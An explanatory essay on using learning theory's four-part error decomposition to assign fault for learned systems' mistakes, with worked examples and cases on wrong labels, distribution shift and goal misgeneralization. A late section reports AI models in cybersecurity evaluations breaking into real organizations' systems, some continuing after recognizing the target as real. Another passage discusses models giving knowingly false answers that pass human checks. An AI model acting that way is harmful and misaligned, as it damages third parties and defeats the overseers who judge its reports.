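# Bayes, approximation, estimation and optimization error as a basis for assigning fault to learned systems

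## The four sources of a learned system's error and the verdict each suggests

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how machines infer general rules from examples and how often those rules go wrong. One of its standard tools splits a trained model's error into four parts: Bayes error, which no predictor could have avoided; approximation error, from searching too narrow a set of predictors; estimation error, from having too few examples; and optimization error, from training that didn't find the best available candidate. Researchers mostly use the split to prove bounds and to decide what to improve next. But when a learned system misreads a scan or turns down a sound loan application, someone also has to decide whether the mistake was excusable and, if it wasn't, who should answer for it. The split seems to offer a way to decide, because most of the four sources are tied to a particular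 stage of the work.

The setting is supervised learning. A training procedure receives examples, each consisting of an input and a label (the right answer for that input), and returns a predictor, a rule that gives an answer for any input, including inputs not among the examples. *On the Relationship Between Generalization Error, Hypothesis Complexity, and Sample Complexity* (Niyogi and Girosi, 1994) gives a medical example in which the inputs include a patient's age and earlier radiation treatment, and the label records whether her breast cancer came back within five years. The theory assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed population and that the predictor will be used on the same population. If it is used on a different population, the difference is called distribution shift.

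### Loss, risk and the best possible predictor

A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, given the true outcome. The simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. A predictor's risk is its average loss over the population, so with the 0-or-1 loss the risk is the share of cases it gets wrong. The pointwise error is the expected loss on one input, and the risk is the average of the pointwise errors, weighted by how often each input occurs.

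Some risk is unavoidable. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) uses the example of guessing a person's sex from height alone. If 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best guess at that height is "male", which is wrong 40% of the time. Neither more data nor a better method can lower that error rate as long as height is the only input. For the 0-or-1 loss, the Bayes predictor picks the more probable label at every input. Its risk, called the Bayes risk, is the lowest that any predictor could reach from the given inputs. Niyogi and Girosi call this an "intrinsic limitation". *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) uses the more common term "irreducible error", and many engineers say "noise floor". A predictor's excess risk is its risk minus the Bayes risk.

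We can't write down the Bayes predictor because we don't know the population's probabilities. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that learning would be trivial if we did.

### From one number to four

A practical training procedure searches only a limited set of predictors, called a model class or hypothesis class, such as all straight-line boundaries or every setting of the weights in one neural network. The best-in-class predictor is the member of the class with the lowest true risk. Nobody can identify it directly, because true risk depends on the unknown population. The average loss on the training examples, called the empirical risk, is computable, and the member of the class with the lowest empirical risk is the empirical risk minimizer. For large models, even the minimizer is hard to find, and training often returns a different member of the class.

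Call the Bayes predictor b, the best-in-class predictor c, the empirical risk minimizer e and the trained model t, and write R for risk. Then

R(t) = R(b) + [R(c) − R(b)] + [R(e) − R(c)] + [R(t) − R(e)]

Every risk on the right except R(t) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes to R(t). R(b) is the Bayes risk. The first bracket is the approximation error, the second the estimation error and the third the optimization error, and together they make up the excess risk. The first two can't be negative, since b does at least as well as any predictor and c at least as well as any in the class. The third can be, because stopping a training run early often lowers the true risk, as *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) notes.

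The equation is an arithmetic identity that holds for any chain of predictors between b and t. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition* (2023) uses a different chain, which splits estimation error in two, and mentions optimization error only as a possible addition. So the sum can't by itself show causation. Any causal meaning it has comes from the choice of intermediate predictors. Perfect training would produce e with the data at hand and, normally, c with unlimited data.

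The terms were introduced at different times, and their origins are less clear than textbook summaries suggest. Statistical learning theory began in Russia in the 1960s. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis supplied its central idea, uniform convergence, which describes when the empirical risk comes close to the true risk for every member of a class at once. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* bounds the true risk by the training error plus a "confidence interval", a margin that shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the capacity of the class (roughly, how many different patterns of labels the class can fit). This differs from the split into approximation and estimation error, and it is more a guarantee than a diagnosis, since the training error combines the effects of noise and a badly chosen class.

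*Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* (Barron, 1994) defines approximation error as the distance between the target function and the closest network of a given architecture, and estimation error as the distance between that closest network and the one estimated from data. These are related to the statistician's bias and variance but not identical to them, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) explains. Barron wrote that statisticians who fit curves had dealt with both errors for decades, while learning theory for neural networks had concentrated on estimation error.

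Barron also proved something that matters for any later argument about blame. For networks with n nodes, N training examples and d inputs, the mean squared error has a bound of the order of

C²/n + (nd/N) log N

where C measures how irregular the target function is. The first piece comes from approximation and the second from estimation. Adding nodes shrinks the first and swells the second. Whoever chooses the size of the network is therefore setting both terms, and the best size depends on how much data there is.

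Bottou and Bousquet added the optimization term in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* (2007) to account for limited computing time. Finding the exact minimizer of the empirical risk takes a lot of computation, and there is little point in minimizing it to many decimal places because it only approximates the true risk. If the number of examples is the bottleneck, engineers can run the optimization until this error is negligible. But if computing time is the bottleneck, a rough optimization can give a lower total error, because the time it saves lets the procedure get through more examples. The term therefore entered the theory as an error a sensible engineer might choose to accept, which is a reason for caution about reading it as a measure of bad engineering. Bottou and Bousquet also average their terms over all the training sets one might have drawn, which suits a comparison of algorithms.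 Judging a particular system requires the terms for the one training set it learned from.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the input is a pair of binary digits. The true label is 1 when the digits differ and 0 when they match. The pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 occur with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A random process flips 10% of the labels in both the training data and the test data, so even a predictor that follows the correct rule counts as wrong 10% of the time. This error rate, 0.10, is the Bayes risk. A predictor that gives the wrong answer for a pair misses 90% of that pair's labels instead of 10%, so each mistaken pair adds 0.8 times its probability to the risk.

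The designer picks linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each digit by a weight, adds the results and answers 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. No linear classifier can follow the correct rule. It answers 0 on 00 only if the threshold is zero or more, and it answers 1 on both 01 and 10 only if each weight exceeds the threshold. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the classifier answers 1 on 11, where it should answer 0. Every linear classifier therefore gets at least one pair wrong, and the risk is lowest when that pair is 11, the rarest. The best-in-class predictor has risk 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

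Next, the data collector gathers ten examples. A perfectly representative sample would contain the four pairs 4, 3, 2 and 1 times, but this one contains them 4, 3, 1 and 2 times. It happens to include no flipped labels. The best-in-class predictor makes two mistakes on this sample, both on 11. Another linear classifier, which answers 1 only on 01, makes one mistake, on the only example of 10. This second classifier is therefore the empirical risk minimizer, even though 10 is twice as common as 11 in the population. Its true risk is 0.26.

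Then the training engineer starts the run from a classifier that always answers 0 and stops it before the classifier changes. This classifier is wrong on 01 and 10, which make up half the population, so its risk is 0.50, the same as guessing by coin flip.

| Input pair | Probability | Bayes predictor | Best linear classifier | Minimizer on the sample | Model returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
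| 01 | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Risk** | | **0.10** | **0.18** | **0.26** | **0.50** |

The differences along the bottom row split the error into 0.10 of noise, 0.08 of approximation error, 0.08 of estimation error and 0.24 of optimization error.

These numbers depend on how the errors are defined. Berner and colleagues measure optimization error on the training data. "Always 0" gets four of the ten examples wrong and the minimizer gets one wrong, so on their definition the engineer's figure is 0.30 instead of 0.24. They also replace estimation error with the largest gap between training and true risk across the class, which is 0.16 here, and count it twice. Their three terms add up to 0.70, while the actual excess risk is 0.40. This is fine for a proof, which needs only an upper bound, but it would be a poor way to divide responsibility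 because the shares add up to more than the error.

### The simple reading, and where it starts to strain

The obvious way to assign fault is to match each part of the error with the people who handled that stage. Nobody would be at fault for noise. The designer would be responsible for approximation error, the training engineer for optimization error, and the data collector for estimation error, or nobody if no more data was available. In the example, the engineer would be responsible for 0.24 of the 0.40 excess error, and the designer and the data collector for 0.08 each.

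The literature's wording makes it easy to read these error terms as assignments of fault. Niyogi and Girosi attribute one part of the error to the network's insufficient "representational capacity" and the other to insufficient information from a finite sample. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), which follows Bottou and Bousquet's convention, describes estimation error as the part of the excess risk "which can be attributed to insufficient data". These descriptions are accurate, but error due to insufficient data is not necessarily the fault of the person who collected the data.

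A term in the sum isn't, in general, the amount of error that the matching person would have removed by doing better. It has that meaning only under particular assumptions about what everyone else did. In the example, the designer and the collector are assigned 0.08 each. Suppose the designer had allowed every possible rule on two binary digits, but the engineer had still stopped the run at "always 0". The risk would still be 0.50. It would also be 0.50 if the collector had instead brought in a million examples and the engineer had stopped in the same place, so neither the designer nor the collector could have removed any error alone. Now suppose the engineer finishes the run, which brings the risk to 0.26, and the designer then allows every rule. The sample contains all four pairs with correct labels, so the minimizer on those same ten examples is now the correct rule, and the risk falls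 to 0.10. This single change by the designer removes both the designer's share and the collector's.

It was luck that a bigger class helped with so few examples, because the usual danger is that it fits the noise in them. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an example in which 90% of labels are +1 at every input, so the best predictor always answers +1 and errs 10% of the time. A procedure that copies the label of the nearest training example also copies the noisy labels, and it errs about 18% of the time. The excess error looks like a data problem, but it persists however large the sample gets. The remedy is to change the method so that it takes a majority vote over many neighbours.

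Vapnik reports a similar effect on a US postal database of handwritten and printed digits, with 9,709 training examples. A five-layer network trained only to minimize empirical risk got 5.1% of the test digits wrong. Methods that also restrained the capacity of the class brought the error down to 4.1%, then 3.95%, then 3.3%, without any more training data. Human readers get about 2.5% wrong. The figures don't separate estimation error from the other parts, so we can't tell exactly which one shrank.

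The designer's choice of function class also affects optimization error, the engineer's term. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* lists three goals for choosing a class, which can conflict: it should fit the training data, its training error should stay close to its true error, and the optimization problem it creates should be efficiently solvable. If the designer neglects the third goal, the search may fail however carefully the engineer runs it.

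### Two questions that share one set of numbers

Part of the confusion is that "did it do well?" can be a question about the training procedure or about the people who set it up. We might be judging whether the procedure returned about as good a predictor as one could ask for, given the class, examples and computing time, or whether people chose those three sensibly. The same error term can be a reason to excuse the procedure and to fault the people.

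Approximation error is the clearest case. A procedure that searches only linear classifiers can't return any other kind of rule, so the 0.08 isn't the procedure's fault. It does look like an oversight by the designer, since adding the product of the two digits as a third input would have let a linear classifier follow the correct rule exactly. But there can be decent reasons for using a narrow class. Niyogi and Girosi mention that it may be the only one available, or one that is easy to build into a chip.

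Estimation error is again not the procedure's fault. The best-in-class predictor made two mistakes on those ten examples and the predictor it returned made one, so nothing in the data justified returning the best-in-class predictor instead. A better all-purpose procedure could not have avoided the difficulty. Berner and colleagues state a "no free lunch" theorem, which says that for every learning algorithm there is some population on which its average risk approaches the Bayes risk arbitrarily slowly. A guarantee of fast learning needs prior knowledge about the population, which people have to supply, usually through the choice of class. Whoever decided to stop at ten examples has to answer for whether ten were enough to rely on.

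Even the noise term can have different causes. A label can be random because the inputs don't determine the answer, as when predicting sex from height, or because a person labelled the example wrongly, as happens when people sort emails into spam and not spam. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf remark that the difference doesn't matter for learning, but it matters a great deal for assigning fault. No procedure can beat the Bayes risk, so the procedure isn't to blame for this error in either case, but somebody could have paid for more careful labelling or measured something besides height.

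Optimization error is the only one of the four that counts against the procedure itself. In the example, the procedure returned a model with four training mistakes when a model with one was available. The engineer may still be blameless if someone else set a computing budget too small for the job, or if stopping early was the better use of the time.

A person is at fault for a positive error of the relevant kind only if three further conditions hold. They must have had control, meaning that some action open to them would have removed the error, which is what makes it avoidable. They must have been able to know at the time that the action was needed. And the action must have been worth the expense, since nobody is careless for declining to spend a fortune on a trivial improvement. Fault is a failure to take care that one could and should have taken, and negligence law has more exact versions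 of the same conditions. An error is excusable when nobody is at fault for it, because nobody could have foreseen it, or prevented it, or prevented it at a reasonable price. An error can therefore be both avoidable and excusable if a party could have removed it, but only at absurd expense.

The engineer in the example does badly on every criterion. The engineer could have let the run continue, could see four mistakes on the ten training examples, and needed almost no computing time for a problem with four possible inputs. The designer also had control, and using the wider class would have added little difficulty, since linear classifiers already cover 14 of the 16 possible rules. It is less clear what the designer could have known, because nobody had told the designer the correct rule. The collector could not have foreseen that this particular sample would be unlucky, but could have foreseen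 that a sample of ten often is. Whether the collector was at fault depends on how hard it would have been to get an eleventh example. The estimation error doesn't measure that difficulty, since it is 0.08 whether each label costs a penny or requires a biopsy.

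## Choosing the loss and the population before measuring anything

In the worked example, the sample of ten looked unlucky because it led to a classifier with risk 0.26 when one with risk 0.18 was available. That judgement depends on the 0-or-1 loss, which treats a mistake on any pair of digits as equally bad. Suppose instead that a mistake on 11 does a hundred times as much harm as a mistake on any other pair. The classifier learned from the sample errs on 10 but gets 11 right, so its expected loss is now 1.25. The old best-in-class predictor errs on 11, and its expected loss is 9.09. Under this loss, the classifier learned from the sample is the best linear classifier, so its estimation error falls from 0.08 to zero with the same data, model class and training run.

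All four terms depend on the choice of loss and population, because each is calculated from the average loss over a population. The Bayes risk also depends on the choice of inputs. If someone chooses the wrong loss or population, all four terms can be tiny while the system causes harm, and no term in the sum corresponds to the person who made that choice.

Before measuring anything, an assessor should therefore write down the target, meaning the recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about, and the loss for each kind of mistake and for declining to answer. (Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing.) The record should also specify the population, including who, where and when, and the inputs available to the system when it decides. For a verdict on fault, it should say who made each choice and what they knew at the time. All this should be written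 down first because an assessor who already knows which patient came to harm can find a loss function that puts almost anyone at fault.

### A health score that predicted cost

A well-known case of a wrong target is a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to help choose patients for a programme of extra care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study of it in *Science*, using the algorithm's scores and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score, an average of 4.8 against 3.8.

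The problem was the label. The algorithm, which didn't use race as an input, was trained to predict how much a patient's care would cost. Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated how ill they were. Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the threshold, and the researchers estimated that the share would be 46.5% if equally sick patients had equal priority.

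The algorithm predicted cost well, and its forecasts were about right for both groups. A richer model class, more records or a longer training run would have brought the scores closer to cost without changing the disparity. The researchers then trained new predictors on the same data, changing only the label. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The researchers also worked with the manufacturer to try a label that combined cost with health, and their measure of the disparity fell by 84%.

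Those results show that the developers had control, since a different label was available and it worked. Whether they could have known about the problem is less clear, but they probably could have. Cost is a convenient label because insurers record it for everyone, but unequal access to care in the United States was well known. A count of diagnoses is also an imperfect label, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer of them.

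### A population that the training data didn't represent

A system can also have the right target and the wrong population. The standard theoretical treatment is a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*. Write S for the source population, which supplied the training data, and T for the target population, on which people use the system. For any predictor h in the model class,

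risk on T of h ≤ risk on S of h + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the ordinary risk, which a test on familiar data estimates. The second measures how much the two populations differ for this model class. Half of d is the largest gap, over all pairs of predictors in the class, between how often the two predictors disagree on S and how often they disagree on T. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the two risks that a single predictor in the class could achieve. If λ is large, no predictor in the class does well on both populations, and a good result on S is little reason to expect one on T.

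The digit example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose the training population stays the same, but the pairs 00 and 11 swap frequencies in use, so that 11 now makes up 40% of cases and 00 makes up 10%. The old best-in-class predictor has risk 0.18 on S, half of d is 0.30, and λ is 0.52. The bound on its risk on T is therefore 0.18 + 0.30 + 0.52 = 1.00, which would hold even if the predictor were wrong every time. Its actual risk on T is 0.42.

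The separate terms are more useful than their total for assigning fault. Anyone with unlabelled inputs from both populations can estimate d, because counting disagreements doesn't require labels. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere could do this before using it. Estimating λ requires labelled cases from the new population, which may not exist yet. Missing a shift in the inputs is therefore much harder to excuse than missing a change in the relation between inputs and labels.

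A shift from S to T can also make the decomposition misleading. Suppose the training engineer had unlimited data from S. The minimizer would be the old best-in-class predictor, with no estimation error on S. On T, that predictor has risk 0.42, while the best linear classifier has risk 0.18, and the decomposition counts the gap as estimation error. Estimation error usually suggests a shortage of data, but more data from S would not close this gap.

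### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the most-cited experiment on this problem in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward, to train agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The software generated many different levels, but in training the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

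The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this goal misgeneralization, where an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but acts as if it had a different goal from the intended one. They distinguished it from capability failure, where the agent can't do anything sensible in the new setting.

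On the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earn the same reward. The two policies therefore have the same risk there and the same values for all four terms, and tests on more levels of the same kind could not distinguish them. Which policy the agent learns depends on which is easier for the training method to learn.

The agents went for the coin far more reliably when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level could cope with coins placed anywhere in the level.

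An agent running to the end of a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score alone doesn't show whether it was seeking the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels, while the baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The same work describes a method that lets the agent keep learning in the altered levels without reward information, and that agent did turn back for the coin.

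Another approach is for the agent to ask for help when it notices something unfamiliar. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* reports moderate success at best. Two simple rules did best. One asked for help when the agent had no strongly preferred action, and the other asked at random moments during play. Several more sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing at random which levels to hand over. Plaut knows of no demonstration of goal misgeneralization outside video games, though he lists many cases of real harm from distribution shift in general. For example, networks trained to find pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals, and a self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it failed to identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

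Obviously nobody was at fault for the CoinRun agent as an experiment. If it had been a product, the designers would have had control, and mixing in 2% of varied levels takes almost no extra effort. It is harder to say what they could have known, because they would have had to guess that the coin's position needed varying. Plaut gives the example of a coffee-making robot that always trained on an uncluttered worktop. When a vase appears there, the training data doesn't determine whether breaking it matters. No designer can list every such object in advance, but since 2021 it has been hard to claim ignorance of the general danger.

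### One error that can't be made good

An average can also hide a severe error. Suppose a hospital system makes a million entries a year and gets 0.1% of them wrong. With the 0-or-1 loss, its risk is the same whether all thousand mistakes are typing errors in discharge notes or one of them is a hundredfold overdose. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, raises this problem about guarantees for systems that keep training on fresh cases. Those guarantees limit the average error, so "single errors could still occur".

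A loss that weights the overdose heavily is better, but it doesn't help much if the test data contain no overdoses. An event that happens once in 100,000 cases will be missing from a random test set of 10,000 about 90% of the time. When it is missing, the measured average will look fine under any weighting.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. That assumption fails for a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In the paper's simplest example, a learner chooses between two actions. One leads to "Heaven", where the reward is high forever, and the other to "Hell", where it is low forever. The learner can't tell which is which without trying one, and it can't undo the choice, so no procedure can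 guarantee a good result without some further assumption.

The choice of measure can even hide the disaster. Regret is how much less reward a learner collects than some reference policy. Some earlier work compares the two only in the situations that the learner reaches. In Hell every action is equally bad, so by that measure a learner that lands there is doing as well as possible from then on. Plaut and colleagues instead start the learner and the reference policy in the same state and let each follow its own path, so regret includes the reward the learner loses by falling into Hell.

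Their reference policy is a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a surgical robot, who shows the right action when asked. At each step the algorithm finds the action an ordinary learning method would take. If the mentor recommended that action in an earlier situation within a set distance of the current one, the agent takes it. Otherwise it asks the mentor. The central assumption, which they call local generalization, is that advice from one situation loses value in another at most in proportion to the distance between them.

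Under these conditions, both the regret and the number of requests for help provably grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. The agent therefore comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor on average, and it asks for help less and less often. The proof first shows that the total extra risk of catastrophe over the run shrinks to zero as the planned run gets longer, then that the lost reward is at most T + 1 times that total.

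The theorem is impressive, but its assumptions are demanding. The agent must observe its situation completely and measure distances between situations perfectly. That would make it a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations, and the CoinRun results show how far off that is. The algorithm also needs to know a suitably limited class of policies that contains the mentor's. Both quantities grow on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With ten dimensions and a million steps, that is about 530,000 requests for help before constants and other factors, so the agent would still be far from self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

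The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor, since an agent that matches a reckless surgeon is reckless too. For assigning fault, I think the impossibility result matters more than the theorem. If an agent without prior knowledge or help takes the action that leads to Hell, the learning procedure isn't at fault, because no procedure could have predicted that outcome. The fault, if there is any, belongs to whoever let the agent learn by trial and error where an error couldn't be repaired.

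### Mistakes and knowing violations

Everything so far depends on what a system does, not on whether it had information that its action was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, uses that information to separate two kinds of risk. In a mistake, the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs will lead to consequences the developer didn't intend. The paper's example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance, and causes a blackout. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for instance by giving a confident answer that passes human checking even though the system has information that the answer is false.

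A footnote broadens "knowingly" to include a learned "instinctive" bias and a system that training has led to "honestly believe" a harmful action is good. The plan also allows the categories to overlap, so the line between them isn't always sharp.

Whether a knowing violation, such as a confident false answer, belongs in any of the four terms depends on the loss. If the loss measures whether human checkers approve, a persuasive falsehood has a low loss, and the best possible predictor under that loss might give exactly that answer. The three parts of the excess risk (approximation, estimation and optimization error) could then all be zero. If the loss measures truth, the false answer counts as an error. It might be estimation error, because the examples included too few falsehoods that the checkers caught, or optimization error, because training stopped at a policy worse than one it could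 have found. Approximation error is less likely, since a system that can represent the truth could presumably also report it.

A system that knowingly gives a false answer has the same pointwise error as one that gives the same answer out of ignorance. The decomposition can't distinguish the two because it doesn't account for what a system knows. The difference matters to the people in charge because the remedies differ. For mistakes, Shah and colleagues recommend more capable systems and ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment. For misalignment, they recommend treating the system as a possible adversary, with monitoring and restricted access. A developer who saw signs of misalignment and responded only with more training data could be at fault even if the estimation error went down.

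### Whether a developer's intent can ever be met exactly

If there is always some error, perhaps nobody is at fault when a model falls short of the intended goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) supplies the premises for that conclusion but draws a different one. It argues that approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all above zero in practice, so a trained model almost surely doesn't fully satisfy the objective its developers gave it. Separately, that objective is only a proxy for what the developers want, so a model can be almost optimal for the proxy and, in principle, arbitrarily bad for the goal. The cost-predicting health score is a mild example of this second gap.

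In the first step, Maier and colleagues mistakenly state that all three error terms are non-negative on the population the model is judged on. Optimization error can be negative there, as early stopping shows, so it could cancel some estimation error. The mistake is easy to fix, because the total excess risk can't be negative and would be exactly zero only by a remarkable coincidence. They also put biased training data under estimation error, which makes it easy to confuse a shift in population with a shortage of data, as described above.

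Even with the repair, the conclusion of this step is weak, because it establishes only that the shortfall isn't zero, and the size of the shortfall is what matters. A model that falls short of its objective by one error in a billion doesn't "satisfy" it, but hardly anyone would mind. The conclusion doesn't excuse developers either, because a particular developer might have been able to remove most of the error even if no developer could remove all of it, as the 84% reduction in the health study shows.

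The argument relies on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Maier and colleagues draw on recent mathematical work about what happens when training optimizes a proxy very hard. If extreme values are more common in the goal than in the gap between proxy and goal, further optimization keeps helping. If they are more common in the gap, further optimization can become useless and then harmful. The proofs cover particular families of probability distributions, and nobody can check which case applies to a general-purpose AI system, because that would require a formula for the goal. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default because a proxy can miss many parts of a complicated goal. That worry is reasonable, but it is a judgement that the theorems don't establish.

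Maier and colleagues propose limiting optimization, either by stopping training early or by restricting what the model can represent. Stopping early deliberately leaves optimization error on the proxy, and restricting the model deliberately leaves approximation error. A simple reading of the four terms would blame the engineer for the first error and the designer for the second, but if Maier and colleagues are right, both could be evidence of care.

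### Six runs out of 141,006

A case from 2026 combines several of these problems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, is the AI company's own account of tests in which its Claude models had to break into fictional computer systems and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation partner. In six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, models gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations.

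The six runs are about one in 23,500, so they would barely affect an average over runs. A score that counts only retrieved secrets would miss them entirely because it doesn't penalize harm to outsiders. The population was also wrong, because the people who set up the tests believed that every run took place in a sealed environment, and some took place in an open one. It's hard to assign the fault to any of the four error terms. More training data or a longer training run might have changed how the models behaved, but neither would have closed the connection.

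The usual conditions for fault are easier to apply. Either organization could have checked the connection before the tests began, and Anthropic says that careful checks and live monitoring would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. Such a check takes little effort compared with the harm of a break-in at a stranger's company. The risk was also foreseeable, because the environment's safety depended on its being sealed. Anthropic wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but that policy doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

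The models' conduct is harder to classify. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, produced four of the six runs. In all four, it eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued the attack. In two of them, it also reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't, and it released software that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model stopped after concluding that its target was real. The first two models' actions look like more than simple mistakes, but whether they count as knowing violations depends on how much weight to give a false statement in the instructions.

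In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. But a month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems in these incidents and a further one reported by the UK AI Security Institute. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet established how far the models knew that the systems were real, and an independent review was still being planned. On the evidence so far, the clearest fault lies with the people who ran the tests without checking the connection.

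## Estimating the error that no predictor could avoid

The Bayes risk, the error that no predictor could avoid, is a definite number once an assessor has fixed the loss, the population and the inputs. Anyone defending the system would like it to be large, because it limits how much error can be blamed on the people who built the system. If a system errs in 12% of cases, a Bayes risk of 11% leaves one percentage point that could be blamed on them, while a Bayes risk of 2% leaves ten.

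For a problem with two possible labels and the 0-or-1 loss, the formula is short. Let p be the probability that the label is 1 for a given input. The Bayes predictor is wrong on that input with probability min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two numbers. Averaging over the population gives

Bayes risk = average of min(p, 1 − p)

In the digit example, p is 0.9 for pairs whose digits differ and 0.1 for pairs whose digits match. The smaller of p and 1 − p is therefore 0.1 for every pair, so the Bayes risk is 0.1.

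The data don't include p. Most datasets contain each input once, with one label, which is too little to estimate p, just as a single toss is too little to tell whether a coin is fair. Every method of estimating the Bayes risk therefore relies on some assumption.

An upper limit on the Bayes risk is easy to find. If any predictor achieves a true risk of 5% from the same inputs, the Bayes risk is at most 5%, and a system that errs more often is making some avoidable errors. But someone who wants to excuse an error needs a lower limit, which is much harder to establish.

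### Human performance as a stand-in

The usual shortcut is to measure how well people do the same task. *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), Andrew Ng's handbook for engineers, gives the example of a speech recognition system for which 14% of the audio clips are so unclear that a person can't make out the words. The system gets 15% of its training clips wrong and 30% of the clips in a development set, which engineers keep out of training and use to check progress. Ng splits the 30% into 14 points of "unavoidable bias" (the optimal error), 1 point of "avoidable bias" (training error minus the optimal error) and 15 points of "variance" (development error minus training error). The engineers should therefore work on the variance. If people could understand every clip, the same training error would count as 15 points of avoidable bias, and fitting the training data better would be as urgent as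 reducing the variance.

Ng says that he chose these definitions to help engineers decide what to fix next, and that statisticians define bias and variance differently. His quantities also differ from the four error terms. In the digit example, the empirical risk minimizer has a training error of 10%, the same as the Bayes risk, so its avoidable bias is zero. Its true risk is 26%, so Ng's method would attribute the other 16 points to variance. Half of those points are approximation error, which more data can't remove because no linear classifier has a true risk below 18%. They therefore don't fit Ng's statement that a massive training set can in theory reduce variance to nearly zero.

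The estimate depends heavily on which humans are the standard. Ng imagines a system that diagnoses patients from X-rays. A person with only basic training gets 15% of the images wrong, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a team of doctors who discuss each image 2%. If the system's error is 10%, none of it looks avoidable when compared with the junior doctor's, but at least eight points do when compared with the team's. Anyone who wants to excuse the system therefore has a reason to prefer the junior doctor as the standard. Ng uses the team's 2%, because the optimal error can't be higher than a rate that somebody has achieved.

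Even the team's error rate is only an upper limit on the unavoidable error. Ng also describes a speech system with 8% error on clips where people have 10%, so the unavoidable error there must be below the human rate. He says machines already do better than people at tasks such as deciding whether to approve loans, which makes human performance a poor guide to how many loan decisions a better system could have got right. The 14% in his first example may also be too high, because a machine might recognize words that people can't.

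The comparison also assumes that the people and the system have the same inputs. If the doctors read the patient's notes as well as the X-ray, their 2% error rate isn't an upper limit on the unavoidable error for a system that receives only the image. Their advantage might come from the notes, in which case someone should explain why the system doesn't receive them.

### Soft labels and repeated labels

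A more direct approach is to estimate p for each input. A soft label records a probability, such as 0.7, where an ordinary label records "yes" or "no". In *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022), Ishida and colleagues point out that, with exact soft labels for a random sample of inputs, the Bayes risk can be estimated without training a classifier, by averaging the smaller of p and 1 − p across the sample. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average across samples, and it approaches the true value as the sample grows. They also derive an unbiased version for soft labels with random errors. The estimate can serve as a check on test results, because a model that appears to beat the Bayes risk has probably been lucky or learned the quirks of its test set, unless the estimate is wrong.

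We don't have exact soft labels. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) remarks that only "an oracle" would know them.

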